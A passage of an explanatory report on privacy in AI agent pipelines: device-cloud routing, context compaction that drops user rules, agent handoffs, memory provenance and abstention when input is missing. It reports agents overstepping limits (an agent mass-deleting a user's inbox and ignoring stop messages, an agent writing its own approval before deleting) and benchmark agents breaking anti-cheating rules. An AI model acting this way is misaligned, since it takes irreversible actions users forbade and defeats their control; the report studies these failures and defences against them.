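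Narayan and colleagues built Minions to save money and say that it doesn't address privacy. The extracts it sends to the remote model could contain the details a patient wants to protect. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) describes a stricter division of work, in which the remote model writes a program and a local model interprets the user's data while the program runs. Only the request and any error report leave the device. Error reports can still contain user data, and the system succeeds less often than an agent running entirely in the cloud.

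A third design hides values from the remote model but lets it plan. In *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the remote model might see only that a user has a BALANCE and a RENT. It plans a subtraction, and the device does the sum with the real numbers. *PAAC* warns against replacing the real values with false numbers, because the remote model may do the arithmetic itself and return a wrong result. On three sets of agent tasks, the system was on average 15% to 36% more accurate than other device-cloud systems and leaked between a sixth and a half as much.

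Yuan and colleagues require a remote model and a local model to agree before a task ends. The remote model has the whole plan but not the real values, while the local model has the real values but only the current step. This check should catch a failed payment or an empty search result. It may miss a malaria risk, because the remote model, which has the medical knowledge, would see only the placeholder COUNTRY, and the local model, which could read "Mozambique", might not connect it to malaria.

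### How much each design reveals

In *Empowering Edge Agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of sharing work between a local model and a remote one, GLM-5.3, on 128 office-style tasks. The table gives the average completion score and the percentage of sensitive items that reached the remote model for two of the local models tested. Qwen3.5-9B represents what a device can run now, and Qwen3.7-Plus stands in for a future local model.

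| Design | 9B: completed | 9B: exposed | Plus: completed | Plus: exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 39.1 | 0 | 71.3 | 0 |
| Router picks a model for each task | 43.6 | 12.6 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Router picks a model for each step | 52.7 | 27.5 | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| Local model hands over single steps | 52.9 | 16.5 | 74.2 | 43.4 |
| Local model asks for advice | 60.5 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
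| Remote model only | 82.7 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 87.0 |

With the weaker local model, remote help made a large difference. With the stronger one, the four shared designs differed by less than four points in completion but by 66 points in exposure. Asking for advice exposed nearly as much as sending everything and gained 5.5 points in completion over the local model alone. None of these routers used sensitivity as a criterion, so one that did might expose less.

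The researchers left out tasks that both the local and the remote model always solved, so the gap between models probably looks wider than it would in everyday work. Low exposure can also mean that a model failed. A much smaller model, with two billion parameters, revealed only 2.7% of the sensitive items when it could hand over steps, but its completion score was just 15.9. *AgBench* (2026) also notes that exposure can be low because a task failed before any data reached the cloud. It reports that exposure depends on which agent leads, too, since a lead agent in the cloud may need the task's files and the local agent's reports.

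Weak models are also bad at recognizing when they need help, so a small model not asking for help is weak evidence that it doesn't need any. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a program decided which steps of a task to hand over. It scored 0.729 with a local model of half a billion parameters and 0.899 with one of three billion, on the same scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The two-billion-parameter model in the office tasks did only 1.2 points better when it chose which steps to hand over than when a program chose the same share at random.

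### Protecting data without removing it

The alternative is to let a capable model read the full text and restrict who else can see it.

| Method | Protects against | Main cost | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model on site | Outside providers | Hardware, staff and some loss of ability | The organization's own staff and security |
| Secure enclave | The server's operator and other software on the machine | Special hardware, some speed, harder fault-finding | The chip maker and the code inside the enclave |
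| Encrypted inference | Anyone who controls the server | Very heavy computation | The encryption software and whoever holds the key |
| Short retention | Later theft, reuse or legal demands | Less evidence for investigators | The provider, while it handles the request |

An organization that runs its own model usually needs one with downloadable weights. In late 2026, the best of these trail the leading closed models by months. Many organizations lose more capability because their hardware can only run smaller models. On the office tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.1 without help and Qwen3.5-27B scored 61.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also downloadable but needs far more hardware, scored 72.9. A hospital with a good server can therefore avoid much of the loss it would face if it ran a model on a phone or laptop.

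A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that the server's operator can't read it. Before sending data, the user's device can request a signed statement of which code the enclave is running, and send nothing if it isn't the expected code. The model inside the enclave works on the unencrypted text, so it loses no context. But the enclave can't stop approved code from putting private data into a log or a web search, and researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing or tampering with the hardware. A hospital worried mainly about a cloud company's staff may find these risks acceptable.

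Encrypted inference goes further. One method, homomorphic encryption, lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. In *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider the amount of computation and communication this requires to be a barrier to clinical use. Another method, secure multi-party computation, splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them sees the whole input. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) applies it only to choosing the model, which takes much less computation than running one. This hides the request from the router, but the chosen model still has to read it.

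Sheth and colleagues' less compute-intensive method replaces each sensitive word with a fixed code before the text leaves the device. They trained ClinicalBERT to sort medical abstracts into five categories. It was right 62.5% of the time on plain text, 58.4% with the sensitive words in code and 49.2% with every word in code. The codes come from encryption, but they work more like consistent pseudonyms, because the model can learn only which categories a code often appears in, not what the code means. If the code for "Mozambique" never appeared in training, the model couldn't connect it to malaria.

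Short retention doesn't affect the answer, because the model sees everything while it works. It also doesn't stop an intruder or employee from reading the request during that time. A zero-retention contract relies on the provider to keep its word and can limit later monitoring.

A hospital could combine these methods by running the strongest model it can on site and sending difficult letters to a larger model in an enclave. Since the local model may fail to identify a difficult letter, the hospital should also send the larger model a random sample of the letters on which the local model seemed confident, and compare the two models' answers.

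## Summarizing a long task without losing its rules

Routing determines which model sees the data when a task begins. If the task is long, the model may later have to continue from a summary of its own work, and it can break a rule that the summary left out.

### How compaction works

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the model's replies and everything that tools return, such as web pages or emails. An agent that works for hours can produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold.

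Compaction replaces this history with a summary so that the agent can continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most agent software does it:

1. The software keeps count of the tokens in the history.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window, the software asks a model to summarize the work so far. This is normally the same model that is doing the task.
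3. The software starts a fresh context with the summary, the developer's standing instructions and a request to continue. The old history is no longer in the window.
4. The agent works from the summary until the window fills again. The next summary then covers the old summary and the work done since.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), summaries of 100,000-token histories were only roughly 350 to 860 tokens long. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were only slightly shorter, so a longer history leaves less room for each detail.

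Developers usually compact a history to shorten it, not to protect privacy. But compaction discards context just as redaction does, and nobody can recover a lost rule from the summary. Designers also deliberately give agents similar summaries so that each agent learns only what it needs to know. This can backfire. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that web agents that lacked a detail often took it from sources the user hadn't authorized, and so disclosed more.

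### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk. Yue messaged it three times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was running on.

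The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue and lists one news report. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, so compaction was probably not the only fault.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation with a similar task. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had to review 460 emails and suggest deletions, but not act until the user told it to. The emails exceeded the researchers' 100,000-token limit, so each session included a compaction. A script then prompted the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

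| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. This comparison is more informative than comparing the figures from before and after compaction, which cover different stages of the task. The exact rates are uncertain because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going".

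Repeating the instruction did not fully solve the problem. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the delete tool at the same time as it asked for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed, because at least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

The mail tool in this experiment carried out every deletion without checking for approval. A tool that blocked any deletion the user had not approved would have prevented all of these errors, whatever the summary contained.

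### Measuring which rules survive

Yue's instruction is a side constraint, a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done. Removing a side constraint leaves the goal the same but changes which actions are acceptable. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 such constraints, including "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form." An agent that loses this constraint during compaction may disclose more than the user allowed.

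The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 chats, 50 histories of tool use and 50 histories of online research, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. They measured retention as the share of summaries that still contained the constraint in any wording, as judged by GPT-5.4. They measured compliance as the share of later requests for which a model, made to choose between two responses, picked the one that followed the constraint.

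A model that guesses will comply about half the time. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues calculate effective retention:

(c − b) / (u − b)

Effective retention is (c − b)/(u − b), where c is compliance after compaction, b is compliance when the history never contained the constraint, and u is compliance when the constraint appears directly after the summary. If these are 60%, 50% and 90%, effective retention is 10/40, or 25%. Although 60% compliance might sound tolerable, compaction has removed three-quarters of the constraint's effect.

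On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the inserted constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history and the prompt. Keeping the five most recent turns saved almost none of the constraints that came at the start.

Constraints survived better in short histories and near the end of long ones. With one summarizing prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the start of the tool-use histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Users tend to state their rules at the start, where they were least likely to survive. Emphasizing a constraint helped less than placing it late. With another prompt, the same model kept 9% of plainly worded constraints and 24% of those the user had marked as important and applying to the whole session.

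Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping the constraints separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction that should last. If so, the model adds a one-sentence version of it to a list, which the software attaches to the summary after compaction. The table gives percentages.

| History | Retention, summary alone | Retention, separate list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, list attached |
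|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

The figures for summaries alone are below the overall average of 17%, probably because they exclude GPT-5.4-mini. With summaries alone, compliance was close to what guessing would produce.

The extractor may do worse with real users, because each constraint in the default test began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it easy to recognize as lasting. The extractor also has instructions to ignore anything that applies only to the current task, which could include "don't act until I tell you to". Wang and colleagues report no inbox sessions that used the extractor. Their procedure also has no step for removing a rule from the list if the user later withdraws it.

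One test of ordinary compaction used 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Yet the model chose the compliant response at least 80% of the time, even with a method that kept less than 1% of the constraints. Many of these probably matched what a coding agent would do anyway, or left traces elsewhere in the history. Losing a constraint matters most when the user wants something the agent wouldn't do by default, such as stopping to wait.

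### Good scores with missing rules

An agent can lose its rules and still finish its task well. Salle and colleagues gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing the results of machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Agents built on GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice or less at the highest.

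The threshold made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The study covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects. Results for training a model varied too much to support a conclusion.

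The program-building task had three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary in a run dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. The mix of models may explain part of this rise, because the GPT models summarized often and also dropped more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

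This part of the study shows that rules disappear from summaries, but not that losing them leads to violations, because the agents that cheated began before their first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the violations could even cause the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing a rule causes harm.

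To see what happens when a person guides the work, the researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them overall, but the losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. A coding agent saves its progress in files, so after compaction it can reopen a half-finished program and see what it has built. The user's ban on internet access exists only in the conversation, so if the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it by rereading the files. Benchmarks rarely reveal the loss because they mostly score the finished work.

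The 81% here and the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests conflict less than they appear to. The 81% includes requested features, which were the largest category and one of the best preserved. It also comes from real sessions with a commercial coding agent, while most of the compaction methods behind the 17% used small or older models, or no language model at all.

A possible remedy is to save the full history in a file and give its location in the summary. When Salle and colleagues tried this, task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A saved history could still help an agent recover a rule, but only if the agent has a reason to look for one.

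### Summaries of summaries

After the first compaction, each new summary relies partly on an older one. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this hurts performance, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. A model given the designer's 300-character note nearly always won, so the limit left enough space for the rules.

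After eight rounds, the chain of agents had learned roughly as much as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, the notes lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of the full history.

Liu then let the writer of each note read the complete record of earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. With the stronger models, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. So most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, and a smaller part came from the length limit.

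Agent software should therefore write each new summary from the original history where it can. If the history is longer than the model's context window, the summarizer will have to read it in parts. Someone must also store that history, which creates another copy of any personal data in it.

### Memories that lose their source

Many agents also keep a memory between tasks. The software picks out facts and preferences from past conversations and stores them as short statements. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "authority collapse" for cases where a stored statement loses the limits its source placed on its use.

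Suppose an agent reads a third party's report that its user lives in Seattle. It stores "The user lives in Seattle", as it would if the user had said so. Weeks later the user asks it to update a profile, and the agent enters Seattle. The statement may be true, but only the user's own word should have authorized the change.

Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. They found authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations, meaning that some unauthorized claims became memories that appeared to carry more authority than they had. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorized claims. On average, 17.8% of unauthorized claims became such memories, and 74% did not enter memory.

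The researchers then gave models memories with no source and asked them to act. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the memory lowered the rate of unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that stated what the memory could be used for lowered it to 2.7%.

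In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, a model assigned these labels automatically. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed authorized tasks rose from 139 to 140. Most authorized tasks failed with or without labels, partly because the agent had never stored a fact it needed. Permissions in a real company would be harder to label than those in the test, where only the user's own statements could authorize an action. That simple policy partly explains why the labels prevented every unauthorized action.

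Privacy filters can cause the same problem by deleting the name of whoever made a statement. Replacing the name with a label such as "user" or "outside document" would preserve the distinction between sources without identifying anyone.

### What gets lost between agents

A shorter message between agents can cause a privacy leak if it keeps a secret but drops the instruction to protect it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues studied this in *Facts Without Rules* (2026), using 36 scenarios where one agent summarizes a conversation for another. For example, a user might mention an appointment with an immigration lawyer and ask the agent not to tell the coordinator.

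When summaries were capped at 25 words, all three models tested kept nearly all the facts needed for the task, scoring at least 0.97 out of 1. They scored only 0.56 to 0.69 on keeping the limits on sharing. Raising the cap to 40 words brought those scores up to between 0.71 and 0.92, so much of the loss came from the very tight cap.

The wording of a limit affected whether the next agent obeyed it. GPT-5-mini directly disclosed the sensitive fact in 44 of 48 cases when there was no limit, in 35 when the limit was "use discretion", and in 2 when the message stated that the fact was confidential. In *Facts Without Rules*, a separate field listing who may receive each fact prevented all direct disclosures by the two main models. But the researchers filled in that field from the correct answers. When they made 30% of the entries wrong, one model disclosed the fact in 11 of 48 cases and the other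 in 15.

A rule can also stay in the message but no longer sound mandatory. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a reviewing agent notices that nobody has approved sending a security summary to a vendor. The next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the last agent sends the summary. In the paper's experiments, after several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer conveyed that the agent had to stop, and 31.9% led to a forbidden action.

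Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged handoffs by adding four things: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced the rate to zero, but adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. The agents were told to treat mere caveats as non-binding, which probably made the damaged handoffs more dangerous than in ordinary use.

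Agents can lose evidence when they exchange only their conclusions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents, one that knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each correctly estimates a 50% chance that they match. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but they would know whether the connectors match if they exchanged the connector types. In 60 test cases that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave all 60.

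This complicates data minimization, because a conclusion usually reveals less than the evidence behind it. Letting agents share only conclusions may protect the data but prevent them from reaching the right answer.

Even when agents are allowed to share evidence, they often don't. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) divided the facts for each of 65 decisions among a group of agents. No agent could find the right answer from its own facts, and the facts they all had pointed to a wrong one. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. They could use a fact once an agent mentioned it, but they tended to settle on an answer based on the facts they all had and did not ask what else the others might know.

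The 15 models in that study are no longer current, and a simple structured way of communicating improved the results substantially. Still, anyone who divides a record among agents for privacy should compare the group's answers with those of one agent that has the full record.

### A handoff format

These results support a handoff with five parts, whether the recipient is the same agent after compaction, another agent or a human reviewer. The example below is for a hypothetical inbox task like Yue's.

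| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Suggest which emails to archive or delete. |
| Standing rules, verbatim | "Don't act until I tell you to." (User, message 1. Still in force: delete nothing. Only the user can lift this. Until then, add to the list of suggestions.) |
| Evidence with its source | 212 of 460 emails read. 140 look like promotions (agent's judgement). The user still wants the travel newsletter (user, message 9). |
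| What was left out | The text of the emails, and the reason for each suggestion. |
| Where to fetch it | Emails by number through the mail tool. Full history in the session file. |

Software should copy the standing rules word for word from the user's messages, because a model that rewrites them may soften them. The note after the quoted rules covers the four things that Sun and colleagues added to damaged handoffs. The note also needs updating when the user changes or withdraws a rule, so that the agent doesn't wait for permission it already has.

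The evidence should include observations as well as conclusions, so that the recipient can combine them with its own. Each source needs a label, preferably in a separate field that software can check before the agent acts. Facts that can be shared only with certain recipients need a similar field listing who may receive them.

The last two parts let the sender keep the message short without predicting every question. Chu and Shen tested two agents, one holding a long table and the other needing a single entry from it. The final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent had to send a short message without knowing which entry mattered, and in all 100 when the second agent asked first. But a recipient can ask only if it knows what kind of information exists, so the handoff should describe what it leaves out.

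In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose checking every summary before an agent uses it. Software keeps a list of the user's constraints, a model checks whether each one is still in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if any is missing. The software also records which constraints survived and where the full history is stored. Shah and Kathrotia note that nobody has yet measured how well the model's check works on real failures. For deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo, the software should also require the user's approval, since agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context.

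Copying a user's rule verbatim can reveal the information it was meant to protect. For example, anyone who reads "Don't tell the coordinator about my immigration lawyer" learns that the user has one. If the next agent doesn't need to know about an appointment with the lawyer, the sender should leave out both the appointment and the rule, and pass on only that the user is busy at that time.

The format also can't supply what the sender never understood. In Liu's games, asking agents to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference, because they had not yet worked out the hidden rules. The format should help more when the sender knows exactly what is missing, as a privacy filter does. In the referral case, the filter could have added "Travel history withheld; available from the records desk" to the letter. The nurse would then have known what to ask for, and the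 letter would still not have revealed the country or the date.

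## Making a model notice that information is missing

Telling a model that a filter withheld the travel history helps only if the model acts on that warning, for example by asking for the history or leaving the case to a person. Both are forms of abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for more when the information supplied is insufficient. Models often answer confidently instead.

### What a model could detect

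Whether a model could notice a gap depends partly on how the filter removed the information. The table shows three filtered versions of the referral letter about the engineer who flew home from Mozambique.

| Method | Filtered text | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gap | A man with a fever and a headache flew home from [COUNTRY] on [DATE]. | The labels |
| Silent deletion | A man with a fever and a headache. | None in the text, though a doctor would expect a letter about a fever to mention travel |
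| False surrogate | A man with a fever and a headache flew home from Denmark nine days ago. | None, unless another detail conflicts with Denmark |

A model that ignores a marked gap has made an avoidable mistake. But if the travel details are deleted without a marker, the engineer's letter is identical to one about a man who never travelled, so even a more capable model would have to ask about travel in both cases or in neither. If one such letter in 50 originally described a relevant trip, a model that always asks will ask 50 times for each relevant trip it finds.

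A false surrogate fills the gap left by the real detail, so the model may not ask for that detail when it should. A notice that the countries in the letter are invented would mark the real ones as missing.

### Why models answer anyway

One reason is that many tests give a model a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help its score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out that this gives models and the companies that build them an incentive to attempt every question.

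Suppose a wrong answer costs k points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), and abstaining scores zero. Answering is therefore better only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is more than 90% likely.

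The other reason is that partial evidence can look like enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches for documents and gives them to a model along with the question. The paper calls the documents sufficient if they contain the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

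A program can apply this definition without knowing the right answer. The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and documents by hand, and the labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched theirs 93% of the time. They then used that model to sort questions from three benchmarks by whether the documents contained enough information, and compared how other models behaved on the two groups. The table shows how often three models abstained, including on questions where the documents were sufficient.

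| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this decline is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. The errors are more worrying when the documents lack the information needed to answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient documents may have been harder, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

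Models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose documents were insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they guessed correctly, which happens half the time on a yes-or-no question. A triage model that only chooses between "urgent" and "not urgent" will often guess correctly too. A hospital therefore can't infer from a good score that its filtered letters contain enough information.

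### What reasoning training did to abstention

An early test found that training a model to reason at length made it worse at noticing missing information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it also gave a partial answer.

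Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with incomplete patient details. Meta's larger Llama models did hardly any better than its smaller ones.

Three of the datasets closely resemble silent deletion, because the researchers made them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They then compared two reasoning models with the models each was trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% across the benchmark, and it reduced abstention even in mathematics, where such training improves accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Giving one of them more time to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

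The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but fail to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones. A program that checks the reasoning for doubts could catch some of these cases, but it would also raise false alarms, because some models express doubts about questions they can answer.

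Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers caused the decline. They found a similar drop in another family of models after a training stage that used such rewards. But the 24% figure comes from just two reasoning models, both now old. Tests of a third model, OpenAI's o1, with different amounts of reasoning gave mixed results.

### How often current models guess

The best figures for late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

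Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October. Artificial Analysis gives much lower rates for two Google models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

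These figures concern missing knowledge, not redacted input. A model that declines to name an obscure composer may still diagnose a fever from half a letter, because its training covered fevers well and nothing in the letter shows that the rest is missing. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no documents, but often answered wrongly when given insufficient documents. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model with a low guessing rate, but it would still have to test the model on filtered letters.

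### Whether medical models ask for missing facts

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested this more directly with three recent models. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, which gave 200 cases. The model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item or pass the case to a clinician. The prompt did not indicate whether any evidence was missing.

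| Model | Asked for more when it already had everything |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% |

Qwen asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it, so it did respond to missing information, but it often kept asking when there was no more evidence to get. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases whether it had three-quarters of the evidence or all of it. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases.

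Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen requested useful information, by comparing the item it chose with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving its chosen item, compared with 57.1% after a random item. But its diagnoses were right 64.8% of the time after the chosen items and 66.7% after the random ones. Receiving its chosen item may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but not more accurate when it did.

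Giving Qwen the options to ask or defer, in addition to diagnosing or abstaining, prevented 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of 105 correct ones. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed, because Qwen made new errors in other cases.

The study is small, and GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning turned off. Some of Qwen's needless requests may also have been sensible, since a complete record can still be inconclusive and Qwen's input didn't show whether anything had been withheld. A list of withheld fields would have shown this. Yang and Wu didn't test such a list, but it seems the most obvious way to reduce these requests.

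Better methods of choosing questions seem to help. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that was given published medical cases with one group of facts hidden, such as laboratory results or social history, which often includes travel. The system chose follow-up questions using a measure of how informative the answers would be. This was more accurate than answering at once or asking questions without the measure, whichever group was hidden. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) instead uses a map of medical knowledge to list possible explanations and find which missing facts would distinguish them. For the referral letter, the map would need to connect fever with travel and malaria.

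Some systems send their questions to the clinician. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) gives an example where five questions, starting with one about the names of the medications, raised a medical note's completeness score from 47 to 69. In another example, three questions were enough to correct an injury code. Both examples come from the kind of degraded transcript where the method helped most, so typical gains are probably smaller.

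### Facts that arrive late

A model may still answer wrongly after it gets the missing fact. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The model learns only later how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

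Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original score, so splitting the instruction caused little of the drop by itself. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers.

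Repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when all the pieces came in one message. Software that obtains a withheld fact should therefore start a new conversation with the complete text, so that the model's input no longer includes its first guess.

All of these models are now old, and the problem may be easier to fix than it looked. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is a gap between what users mean and what models infer, not a lack of ability, and reports a method that substantially reduces the loss.

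### What abstention is worth

Suppose a filter removes a needed fact in 30% of cases. The model is right 95% of the time when it has what it needs and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it always answers, the share of wrong answers is

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.215, or 21.5%

Now suppose it abstains on 80% of the affected cases. It answers the other 6% of all cases in that group as well as the 70% with nothing missing, or 76% in total. Its error rate on those answers is

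(0.035 + 0.06 × 0.60) / 0.76 = 0.093, or 9.3%

The table gives the results for 1,000 cases, plus two variations, under the assumption that the affected cases on which the model abstains are no harder than the others.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 785 | 215 | 0 | 21.5% |
| Abstains on 80% of affected cases | 689 | 71 | 240 | 9.3% |
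| Also abstains on 20% of unaffected cases | 556 | 64 | 380 | 10.3% |
| Obtains the missing fact in 80% of affected cases | 917 | 83 | 0 | 8.3% |

By abstaining on 240 affected cases, the model avoids 144 wrong answers but gives up 96 right ones, and somebody then has to handle all 240. Half of the remaining errors come from the 60 affected cases that the model still answers.

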